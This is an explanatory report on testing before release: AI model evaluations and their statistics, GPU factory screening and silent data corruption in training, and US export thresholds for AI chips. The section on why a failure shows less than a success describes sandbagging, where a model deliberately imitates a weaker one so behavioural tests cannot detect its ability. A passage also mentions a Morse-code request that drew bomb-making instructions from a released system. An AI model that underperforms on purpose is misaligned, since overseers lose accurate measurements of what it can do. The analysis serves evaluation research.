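# Testing and grading AI models and AI chips before release

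## What a test before release can and cannot establish

Before an AI product is released, its maker or an outside tester measures some of its properties and gives it a grade. The product may be a model, which is the trained software behind a service such as ChatGPT, or a chip that trains and runs such software. The grade determines who may have the product, for which purposes and with what safeguards. Testing AI models before release is a young and largely voluntary practice. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six American companies pledged in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, though no law required them to at the time.

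### From a measurement to a grade

A model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. It contains a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. Training adjusts these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model for its purpose, typically alternating between refining and testing until it meets their specification.

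A model's weights change throughout training, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. It matters which checkpoint a tester gets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint shortly before public release. By then the company may have been using earlier versions internally for a long time.

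The chips that do this work are accelerators, which are built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics. Google makes its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

A developer turns test scores into a grade by comparing them with a threshold. For example, a developer might test whether a new language model could help somebody make a biological weapon by giving it questions and tasks in biology and recording the scores. A safety policy, written beforehand, sets the threshold, the level of ability at which stricter rules begin, such as meaningful help to a novice. If the scores reach it, the model goes into a different deployment category, in which it might refuse certain requests from the general public. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released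 models with additional safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out this kind of help. The companies had not shown that their models could provide it, but they considered the uncertainty reason enough to add safeguards. Chip makers also measure, compare with a threshold and assign a category when they sort chips of one design into better and worse products by what still works on each, a practice called binning.

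### Capability, reliability and propensity

The biology questions measure a capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries and has suitable tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A capability test sets demanding tasks with checkable answers, supplies tools that might help, and compares the model's score with a reference point, often the performance of human experts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a language model for programming, used several tests, including two on which experts scored 31% and 22%. It judged the model comparable to the experts.

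Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under the conditions it was designed for. Testing it means repeating the same task many times, perhaps reworded or with small disturbances. A model that solves a problem once in thirty attempts has the capability in some sense, but is too unreliable for a payroll department to use. That success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can check each attempt and discard the failures, which is why testers of dangerous capabilities tend to drop the word "reliably" from the philosophers' definition. Researchers at Princeton put 14 frontier models through more than 500 benchmark runs and scored them on twelve reliability metrics taken from safety-critical engineering. They call accuracy necessary but insufficient, and their findings, which they describe as preliminary, are consistent with field reports of AI agents doing worse in use than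 on benchmarks.

Propensity is what a model tends to do in a given situation. A tester puts the model in a position where several courses are open to it and counts which one it takes. The mathematics differs from that of capability, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out. More capability never hurts, so a standard model of test-taking gives the probability of success as

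P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. With a tendency, one can have too much as well as too little. Offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, an agent that wants the highest average payout should take the second, worth $15 on average. A timid agent takes the first and a reckless one the third. So the researchers multiply two curves,

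P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1.

The researchers then pushed each of six families of models towards one pole or the other of a tendency, and set questions easy enough that limits in ability would not affect the answers. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The tendencies were mild (a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, extraversion, a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge), and the researchers had induced them deliberately. The results are therefore far from establishing that a test can measure a tendency that nobody induced and that the model does not show during testing.

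Safety decisions need measurements of both capability and propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses capability to assess whether a system could cause a given harm, and propensity to help assess how likely it is to do so. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers makes the same distinction. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code also directs developers to consider a model's affordances, roughly what its surroundings allow it to do. In practice, capability gets most of the attention. The Code World Model report, for example, contains only one propensity assessment, on whether the model's outputs contradict what it has learned.

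### Why a failure shows less than a success

A model that writes a working exploit for a piece of software during a test has shown that it can, unless the answer had leaked or the grader was broken. A failure may mean that the model is unable to write one, but it may also mean that the prompt was poor or that the model lacked a tool or enough time. Removing these obstacles is called elicitation, and testers do it with better prompts, supporting software, longer computation and extra training on the task.

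*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that on certain tasks changing the elicitation affected the measured ability much more than moving from one model version to the next did. It concludes that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires its signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matched to the abilities of potential misusers. Elicitation takes time, and outside testers often have little. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, compared with the 20 or more that an independent evaluation often needs according to a voluntary standard.

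More time would not close the gap entirely. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that part of it is a matter of logic. The paper describes every agent, including the tester, by which inputs it can tell apart. If a model draws finer distinctions than its tester, it can always ignore some of them and answer as a coarser model would. A coarser model cannot imitate a finer one in the same way, because it must give the same answer to inputs it cannot tell apart, and a tester who sees the difference and tries both will catch it. Passing such a test therefore shows only the minimum a model can distinguish, so no test of behaviour alone can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

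The result concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task, and the proof allows a model any strategy, including ones it might be unable to compute. An imperfect imitation of a less able model may well leave traces. Even so, the practical consequence seems to be that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that it did not underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

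### Ways for a test to be wrong

A false pass is a faulty item that passes a test, such as a chip that multiplies wrongly when hot but that the factory tested only when cold. If the chip also passes every other test and goes on sale, it is called a test escape. A false alarm is a sound item that fails a test, such as a coding model that loses marks because the grader expected a different function name. Making a test stricter usually reduces false passes but increases false alarms.

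The hit rate is the probability that a test reveals a fault that is present. If auditors examine twenty models with a planted fault and find it in twelve, their hit rate is 60%. Coverage is the share of possible faults that a whole set of tests would reveal, so a set that would expose 95 of the 100 possible broken connections in a circuit covers 95% of them. An engineer can list a circuit's connections, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can fail. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a fault people discovered only after the system's release. Testers can still measure coverage against a list that somebody has drawn up, and *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, reports an "uncovered rate" of this sort. Such a figure doesn't account for faults missing from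 the list.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give an example of a test that lacks it. A model with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate will probably do badly at persuasion tasks, and a tester who reads the score as a measure of capability will wrongly conclude that the model cannot persuade. Deciding what counts as a failure raises the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of responses, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. The comparison between the two models depends on whether the tester counts gibberish as a safety failure.

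### What a clean record is worth

If a product fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, a little under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can exclude failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but can't exclude any lower rate. More generally, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% describes the test procedure, in that a product that fails 1% of the time would pass a 300-trial test about once in twenty attempts.

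A 1% failure rate is high for a popular product, because a million daily queries would produce about ten thousand failures. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) asks how many clean tests a regulator should want, given what a mistake costs. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Release makes sense once the clean record has multiplied those odds by 1/(L × O) or less. For a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks a bad release a hundred times worse than a delay, the required number of clean tests depends on the harm rate that would make the model unsafe:

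| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

Assuming that a safe model does harm half as often as an unsafe one gives exactly these figures, and is partly why they are about three times what the 3/n rule would give. The paper describes the first number as easily achievable with existing practice and the last as out of reach. The starting odds are a matter of judgement because no test supplies them, and a test with a low hit rate changes them less than this arithmetic suggests.

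All of this assumes independent trials, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent. The stress-testing study of GPT-OSS and Gemma generated 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been clean, 3/n would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for those 90 prompts. For prompts in general, n is nearer 90 and the bound nearer 3.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count different things when they report results at or near zero. For one figure, OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task. For another, Anthropic counted tasks, with thirty attempts at each. In a figure for Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A "0%" with no denominator may not even mean that there were no failures, because it may be rounded.

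The rule also assumes that the trials come from the conditions of use, and this is the assumption that fails most easily. If 5% of real requests are of a kind that the tests never included, and the model fails on all of them, the real failure rate is at least 5%, whether the model has passed three hundred tests or three million. In general, if a share s of use lies outside the tested conditions, a clean record supports only an upper bound of s + (1 − s) × 3/n on the failure rate, and further testing inside those conditions cannot reduce s. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, draws a related distinction. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar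 questions. Generalized accuracy still does not cover requests unlike the test questions, such as those in Morse code.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for estimating the probability that the next task in deployment will produce a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The method updates an upper bound on that probability after each test, and testing stops when the bound falls below a limit set in advance. The method can correct for differences between test tasks and deployment tasks if the tester knows what those differences are. Without assumptions about what people will ask, however, no number of tests fixed in advance is enough, because the unseen failures might be spread across an unlimited number of rare requests.

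Testers often do not know whether their results will hold outside the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system assessed with restricted access may present different risks once somebody connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to other users. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the test settings.

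### Many chips, one model

The sample size, n, counts different things in chip testing and AI model testing. For chips, it counts physical copies of one design, each with its own defects, since a speck of dust can ruin one chip without affecting the next. If 300 chips from a large batch all pass, up to 1% of the rest may still be bad. The remedy is to test every chip. A buyer whose chip is sound need not care about the others, unless thousands of them work on one calculation.

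Every copy of a model is a copy of the same file, with the same weights and the same faults, so testing a second copy under the same settings is equivalent to running more trials on the first. Here n is the number of situations tested, and the remaining 1% is a share of requests, which is the same in every copy. One round of testing can therefore serve millions of users, but a fault it misses reaches all of them. A small failure rate also gives less protection against someone looking for failures than it does with chips. Someone who wants a chip to miscalculate has to find one of the few bad ones, while someone who finds a request that the model mishandles can send it again or publish it. For people who use that request, the failure rate may be close to 100%.

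This division has exceptions. Two services can run the same weights but behave differently because they use different instructions, filters and tools. And a mistake in a chip's design, unlike a defect caused by dust, is in every chip made from that design, so sorting good chips from bad will not remove it.

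## How GPUs are tested at the factory, and why some still compute wrong answers

A GPU for AI work contains tens of billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that carry out its arithmetic, and no factory can make every GPU without defects. Factory tests catch most of the defective GPUs, but a few pass. In data centres, where thousands of chips may be working on one calculation, these GPUs occasionally return a wrong number without any error message.

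### From the wafer to the data centre

Before mass production, engineers build samples of a new chip and look for mistakes in the design. This stage takes a few weeks to a few months, according to *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022). In every later stage, they look for defects in individual chips.

A factory makes chips on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across, each with room for about sixty copies of the largest GPUs. The first test, wafer probe, happens before the factory cuts the wafer into separate chips. A machine presses fine needles onto the metal contacts of each chip, supplies power and signals, and compares the responses with the correct ones. So that the machine can also test circuits deeper inside the chip, designers connect the chip's storage cells, which hold one bit each, into long chains. The machine shifts a pattern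 of ones and zeros into a chain, lets the circuits run for a moment, and shifts the results out. Software generates these scan patterns from a fault model, a simplified description of what can go wrong, such as a wire stuck at 0.

A large GPU consists mostly of identical processing blocks, so one bad block doesn't have to ruin it. The manufacturer can blow tiny fuses to switch the block off permanently, then sell the chip based on what still works. NVIDIA's GH100, the chip inside its H100 accelerators, has 144 such blocks. The H100 for dense servers has 132 switched on, and the original H100 plug-in card has 114.

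The spare blocks greatly increase the share of chips that can be sold. If each block had a 2% chance of a defect, independently of the others, only about 5% of chips (0.98¹⁴⁴) would have 144 good blocks, but more than 99.9% would have at least 132. The actual share that can be sold is lower because a defect can also hit a part of the chip that has no spare.

Manufacturers also bin chips by speed, since two chips with the same number of working blocks may need different voltages to run equally fast. A chip in a lower bin may have been as good as one in a higher bin before the manufacturer switched off working blocks to fill orders for the cheaper product or to stay under the performance limits in US export law.

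The factory then cuts the wafer apart and packages the good chips. For an H100, packaging means mounting the chip next to several stacks of memory on a base that connects them. The factory probes the chips before this step because a chip that fails afterward wastes an expensive package. Packaging can also cause faults, so the manufacturer tests the finished part again.

Some chips work when new but have a weak spot that would fail within weeks. Burn-in is meant to make it fail sooner, by running the chip hotter and at a higher voltage than in normal use. In a system-level test, the manufacturer runs real software on the chip, much as a customer would. This can reveal faults that scan patterns miss, but it is slow. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, reports that manufacturers often consider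 more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical and system-level tests of several hours infeasible.

Large customers test again. The company that assembles the server racks typically tests them for a few days to a week, Dixit and colleagues report, and the data centre's operator runs its own tests for a few hours to a couple of days before the machines do any real work. Until a few years ago, that was usually the last time anyone tested them deliberately.

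### How many defective chips should get through

A formula that T. W. Williams and N. C. Brown published in 1981 estimates how many defective chips a factory ships. Let Y be the yield, the share of chips that come off the production line without a defect, and T the coverage of the tests. Then

share of shipped chips that are defective = 1 − Y^(1−T).

Suppose a chip has n places that could each be faulty with the same small probability p. The chip is sound with probability Y = (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tests cover a fraction T of these places, a chip passes with probability (1 − p)^(Tn), which is Y^T. The fraction of passing chips that are sound is therefore Y/Y^T = Y^(1−T), and the rest are test escapes.

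If half of the chips made are sound and the tests cover 99% of the faults, the share of shipped chips that are defective is 1 − 0.5^0.01, or about 6,900 per million. Raising the coverage to 99.9% cuts this to about 690. A better production line also reduces it. If 90% of the chips are sound and coverage is 99%, about 1,050 per million are defective.

The formula assumes that faults are equally likely and independent of one another. Real defects tend to cluster, and a chip with several faults is easier to catch than a chip with one, so on this count the formula is too pessimistic. Its other assumptions err in the opposite direction. It takes for granted that a test always reveals a fault it covers, or in other words that the hit rate is 100%. It also assumes that the fault model includes every real defect, and that all defects are already there on the day of the test. (It has no bearing on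 sabotage, since someone who alters a chip on purpose can choose a fault that the tests do not cover.)

Data from Google's machines suggest that the optimistic assumptions have the larger effect. Mitra and colleagues report that the industry expects 100 to 500 escapes per million chips over the chips' lifetime, whereas Google's experience points to about 5,000. At a yield of 50%, the formula predicts 5,000 escapes per million when coverage is about 99.3%, and 500 when it is 99.93%. Google's figure is an estimate of how many chips it had to replace because of manufacturing defects, excluding those replaced because of design bugs. Engineers never fully diagnosed most of the replaced chips, but the estimate seems unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

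Incomplete test coverage explains only part of the excess. Google sent fewer than 10% of the defective chips it found back to their manufacturers for detailed analysis, choosing ones that looked instructive. Of these, 28% revealed a gap in the factory's tests, and the manufacturers found a way to close the gap in about two thirds of those cases. Another 29% failed tests they had once passed, so they had deteriorated in use despite burn-in. The manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36%, and the remaining 7% had been damaged in transit.

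### Wrong answers without an error message

Many defective chips crash, which reveals the defect. The more troublesome ones cause silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but its output is wrong. Memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair small errors, but these codes do not protect the arithmetic.

Marginal timing is a common cause of arithmetic errors. A chip works in step with a clock that ticks more than a billion times a second, and each result has to settle before the next tick. If a connection is slightly too thin, the signal through it may arrive late, and the storage cell at the other end captures the wrong bit. Heat can slow the signal further, and so can a dip in voltage when neighbouring circuits are busy. Whether an error occurs also depends on the numbers being computed, because only some of them send a signal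 down the slow path. Transistors slow down with age, so a path that was just fast enough when the chip was new may become too slow.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor with a faulty core, one of the units that can each run a separate program. The core correctly calculated 1.1⁵² as about 142 but returned 0 for 1.1⁵³, which is about 156. The error made rows disappear from a database. Dixit and colleagues ran one fixed calculation every day on another device, which gave the right answer for six months before it failed.

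Since 2021 Meta has estimated that about one device in a thousand computes wrong answers, based on tests with known answers across its fleet. Google's estimate is about the same. On eleven types of machine, Mitra and colleagues found between 318 and 1,857 such chips per million, which they consider lower bounds because no test finds every faulty chip. At Alibaba, a few processors miscalculated checksums, the short codes used to verify data, so a cloud application treated sound data as corrupt and kept requesting it. In papers published in 2023 and 2024, Alibaba's engineers studied about thirty faulty processors, mostly by comparing the final output of test programs with a known correct result.

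Most of this evidence is about central processors (CPUs), but Google found the problem in every type of computing chip it uses. It put checks into thousands of training jobs on accelerators already known to be defective. The median chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. At that rate, ten minutes of the same checking would catch the chip about once in 6,500 attempts. Factory tests push chips much harder than ordinary work, so they are more likely to catch a defect, but a few minutes may still not be enough.

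### A chip that disagrees with itself

*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford and Google, tested an explanation for why these defects are so hard to find. If a defect always gives the same wrong answer to the same calculation, any test that includes that calculation can catch it. The researchers therefore expected the defects that survive factory testing to be mostly inconsistent ones, where the answer depends on what the chip was doing just before.

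Their tool tests for this inconsistency. It takes an ordinary program and adds a second copy of each arithmetic instruction, with the same inputs, and a comparison of the two results. For instructions that read or write memory, it adds a second read and compares the values. On a sound chip the two results always agree. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, so almost any program can serve as a test.

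The researchers ran such programs on more than 3,000 CPU servers that Google had taken out of service for suspicious behaviour. The new checks found 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 found by conventional checks on the same programs' final results. Modified versions of ordinary data-centre programs found another 11. Six servers failed only the conventional checks, possibly because their errors were consistent. Every server in the pool was already under suspicion, so these numbers don't show how common defects are in the whole fleet.

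When the two copies disagreed, one of them was usually right, but in 24% of cases both were wrong in different ways. Ordinary instructions for whole-number arithmetic and memory access failed at only a small share of the places where they occurred in the program, often fewer than 1%. Some vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, failed at most of the places where they occurred, but these places were few and close together.

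The researchers also tried to reproduce the errors with short tests on 14 servers. They took the failing instruction out of its program and repeated it for 100 hours on each core, using the same inputs that had failed before. This reproduced the errors on one server. Short sequences of instructions, with a median length of 15, reproduced them on two. These results are evidence against relying on short tests that isolate one operation at a time.

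Long tests can also fail to reproduce an earlier error. Vavelidou and colleagues tested 20 servers for more than 2,000 hours each. Every server had previously failed at least one test by Google or the manufacturer, but six never showed an error again.

### What one bad GPU does to a training run

Training a language model takes many steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text (the forward pass), then the software works out how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors (the backward pass). The list of proposed changes is the gradient. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they combine their gradients after each step, so a wrong number from one GPU can reach all the others.

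In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated hardware faults by flipping bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training small language models on a healthy GPU. The models stored numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the digits. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the model's error, and nearly all of the harm came from faults in the backward pass.

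One kind of damage came from gradient clipping, a safety measure that limits the size of a gradient. Developers commonly multiply the gradient by τ/‖G‖ whenever its length ‖G‖ exceeds a limit τ. If a fault makes ‖G‖ infinite, the factor becomes zero and the software discards the gradient for the whole step, which in a large cluster would be the work of every GPU. The model still changes because the training method carries over some momentum from previous steps, but it learns nothing from the current batch.

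The researchers then trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps. The models finished 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind a fault-free run, so each fault set training back roughly 30 to 40 steps. A detector that checked for sudden jumps in update size, and repeated the latest step when it detected one, restored normal results for about 1% more computing time. However, the repeated steps in this experiment were always free of faults, which a defective GPU would not guarantee, and the fault rate was far higher than in practice.

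Simulated faults may also differ from real ones. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) argues that earlier analyses overlooked permanent defects that show up only intermittently. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of computing to simulate faults in a GPU's individual logic gates. It found that the resulting errors form patterns across bits and positions, which flipping single bits at random would miss.

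*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied real defects using faulty machines from a production data centre. According to Altenbernd and colleagues' summary, the faults could silently change a model's final weights, and checks on the matrix multiplications mostly failed to detect them.

### ByteDance's checks during training

The largest body of evidence on GPUs in training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations while a model trains. A quick check runs alongside the training and flags suspected errors, and a slower check then confirms or dismisses them.

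Some of the quick checks use arithmetic shortcuts. To check a matrix product AB, the software can add up each row of the finished product, or it can add up the rows of B first and multiply A by those sums. The two results should be equal:

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. Take a matrix A with the single row (1, 2) and a matrix B with the rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The product is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. The rows of B add up to 7 and 11, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 is also 29. If a faulty GPU returned (13, 17), the first sum would be 30. For large matrices the second route takes far less work than the multiplication itself. AEGIS uses a similar identity for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to others in the text.

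This method is decades old, but it works badly in AI training because bfloat16 keeps only two or three decimal digits. Rounding alone makes the two sums differ, which can hide a real fault. GPUs do their internal additions in a more precise 32-bit format and round afterwards, so AEGIS takes its sums before the rounding. In tests with artificial faults, sums taken after the rounding reached a comparable detection rate only when the faults were about 10,000 times larger.

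The other quick checks use work that the GPU already does twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them in the backward pass. AEGIS computes a short fingerprint of the results each time. If the software is deterministic, the two fingerprints must match exactly, with no allowance for rounding error.

In the second stage, AEGIS compares the fingerprints, or repeats the suspicious part of a multiplication and compares the two results bit by bit. It does most of this while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs, and reports a fault only after confirming it. Training can then restart from the last checkpoint without the faulty GPU.

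During 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. Fingerprints detected 12 of them, and the arithmetic checks and related warnings detected the other six. Other methods found one more faulty GPU, which made its error in a part of the calculation that AEGIS did not check.

That is one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The true rate may be higher, partly because ByteDance saved time by running the arithmetic checks on only a sample of the calculations. The rate fell as the company removed bad GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second. On a 10,000-GPU cluster, that would be a drop from one every five or six days to one every two weeks. Other developers have reported similar rates.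 Altenbernd and colleagues cite one disruption every one to two weeks for Google's Gemini models, and six in 54 days for a training run at Meta.

Every fault that AEGIS detected recurred on the same GPU, after seconds to days, so the faults were permanent defects rather than one-off events such as cosmic ray hits. They were still hard to reproduce. When the researchers trained a small model 50 times on one of the faulty GPUs, under identical settings, only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every diagnostic test after a restart but was corrupting data again a month later. On a third, the wrong values formed a regular grid in the output, in groups of four neighbours, much as one would expect from the simulations of logic gates.

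### Longer screening or checks during use

A manufacturer or data-centre operator could test chips for longer before they enter service. At the factory, the obstacle is throughput, because replacing a ten-minute test with an eight-hour one would require 48 times as many test stations for the same output.

An operator has more room. ByteDance's checks cost 0.86% of its computing time, which for a GPU that runs for three years adds up to about nine days. For the same price, the company could test every new GPU for nine days before using it. Whether this would be a good trade depends on how many faults the extra days would reveal, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Mitra and colleagues counted where Google caught the defective machines of one widely used type, with each row of the table covering only machines that the earlier rows had missed:

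| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines | Per million machines |
|---|---|---|
| A few days of tests after installation, before any real work | 12% | 479 |
| Later tests, in idle moments or during maintenance | 29% | 1,099 |
| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

ByteDance had a similar experience. It screens all GPUs before they join a training cluster. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's thorough, hours-long diagnostics on eight machines that had passed this screening and later corrupted data. The diagnostics found two of the eight, while AEGIS found all eight over ten training runs on each. This comparison understates how well the diagnostics work in general, because earlier tests had removed the machines that such tests are good at finding. An earlier study that Lei and colleagues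 cite reports a detection rate of about 70% for the same kind of diagnostics. But the lower rate is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to extend its screening, because the added tests would run on machines that had passed the existing ones. Screening also cannot find defects that develop afterwards.

Checks during use take up 0.86% of the cluster's time for as long as they run. At one incident every eight days, that is about 100 minutes per incident. At the lower rate in the second half of ByteDance's deployment, it is about three hours. The checks are worthwhile if an undetected incident would waste more of the cluster's time than that. Judging by the 30 to 40 steps lost in the Berlin experiments, a single isolated error probably would not, since a step often takes seconds. But a defective GPU left in place will make more errors. Meta wrote in July 2025 that corrupted gradients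 can take weeks or months to notice, during which training appears to make progress. Continuous checks therefore look like the better choice for large training runs, though nobody has published a measurement of how much time the incidents would have wasted without them.

The trade-off is different for ordinary servers, whose programs seldom calculate anything twice. ITHICA's duplicate instructions made test programs take 2.2 times as long on average, or 1.6 times as long with less frequent comparisons. That is acceptable on a machine suspected of being faulty, but far too slow for all machines all the time. Meta instead uses two tools that run short tests. One tests machines that are out of service for maintenance, for about a minute on average. The other runs alongside normal work in bursts of around 40 milliseconds.

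For one family of CPU defects, Dixit and colleagues found that the maintenance tests caught 93% of the faulty machines that either tool detected, but took about six months to cover the whole fleet. The short bursts caught 77%, most of them within 15 days. They also found the 7% that the maintenance tests missed, because switching rapidly between test and normal work provokes faults that a long, steady test does not. Meta has since added a third tool that looks for suspicious patterns in software errors instead of running tests. Meta reports that this tool outperforms the testing tools by 41%, which fits Google's experience that analysing crashes finds more defective machines than testing does.

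Screening chips before use is still worthwhile because a defect is easiest to deal with before it can corrupt real work. Operators can also repeat the screening later. Google rescreens its cloud machines whenever a substantially better test becomes available, and replaces any CPU it finds to be defective.

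## The US rule that grades AI chips for export to China

The US government sorts AI chips by performance to decide which ones American companies may sell to China. The most powerful chips have needed an export licence since 2022, and for a long time the government refused these licences by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, now decides case by case for some of these chips under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026.

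To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP), a measure of calculating speed, of less than 21,000. Its total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory chips, must also be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. BIS still presumes that it will refuse exports of any chip that reaches either limit. The same presumption applies to resales from other countries and to exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

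A chip below the limits can get a licence only if the exporter and buyer meet further conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them. The total TPP of the chips it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product it has shipped to American customers. The buyer must not be a military user or give one remote access, and must explain how it screens its customers and secures its premises. An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment before it leaves.

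### Calculating TPP

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. The export regulations define TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the highest number of these combined steps that the chip could theoretically perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the length that gives the highest TPP counts. Many chips also have a shortcut for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros, and the regulations ignore the extra speed it provides.

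Nvidia's (2023) data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with the footnote "With sparsity". This shortcut doubles the speed of Nvidia's chips, so the figure that counts is 1,979 trillion, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Anyone who missed the footnote would get 31,664 and conclude that the H200 was far over the limit. The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. AMD lists 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the MI325X without the shortcut.

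| | H200 | MI325X | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 20,919 | 21,000 |
| Share of the TPP limit | 75% | 99.6% | |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| Share of the bandwidth limit | 74% | 92% | |

AMD's figure comes from 304 processing units that each perform 4,096 operations per clock tick, at 2.1 billion ticks per second. Raising the clock speed by 0.4%, or switching on two of the 16 units that AMD leaves off to allow for defects, would bring the chip to the limit. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher says in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) that the rule looks rather narrowly tailored to these two products, and the MI325X's small margin supports that reading. Nvidia's next-generation B200 is well outside the limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

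### What the laboratory checks

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China or another country in Group D:5, a list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else involved, or profit from the export except through its testing fee. But the exporter chooses the laboratory, which gives laboratories a reason to accommodate exporters.

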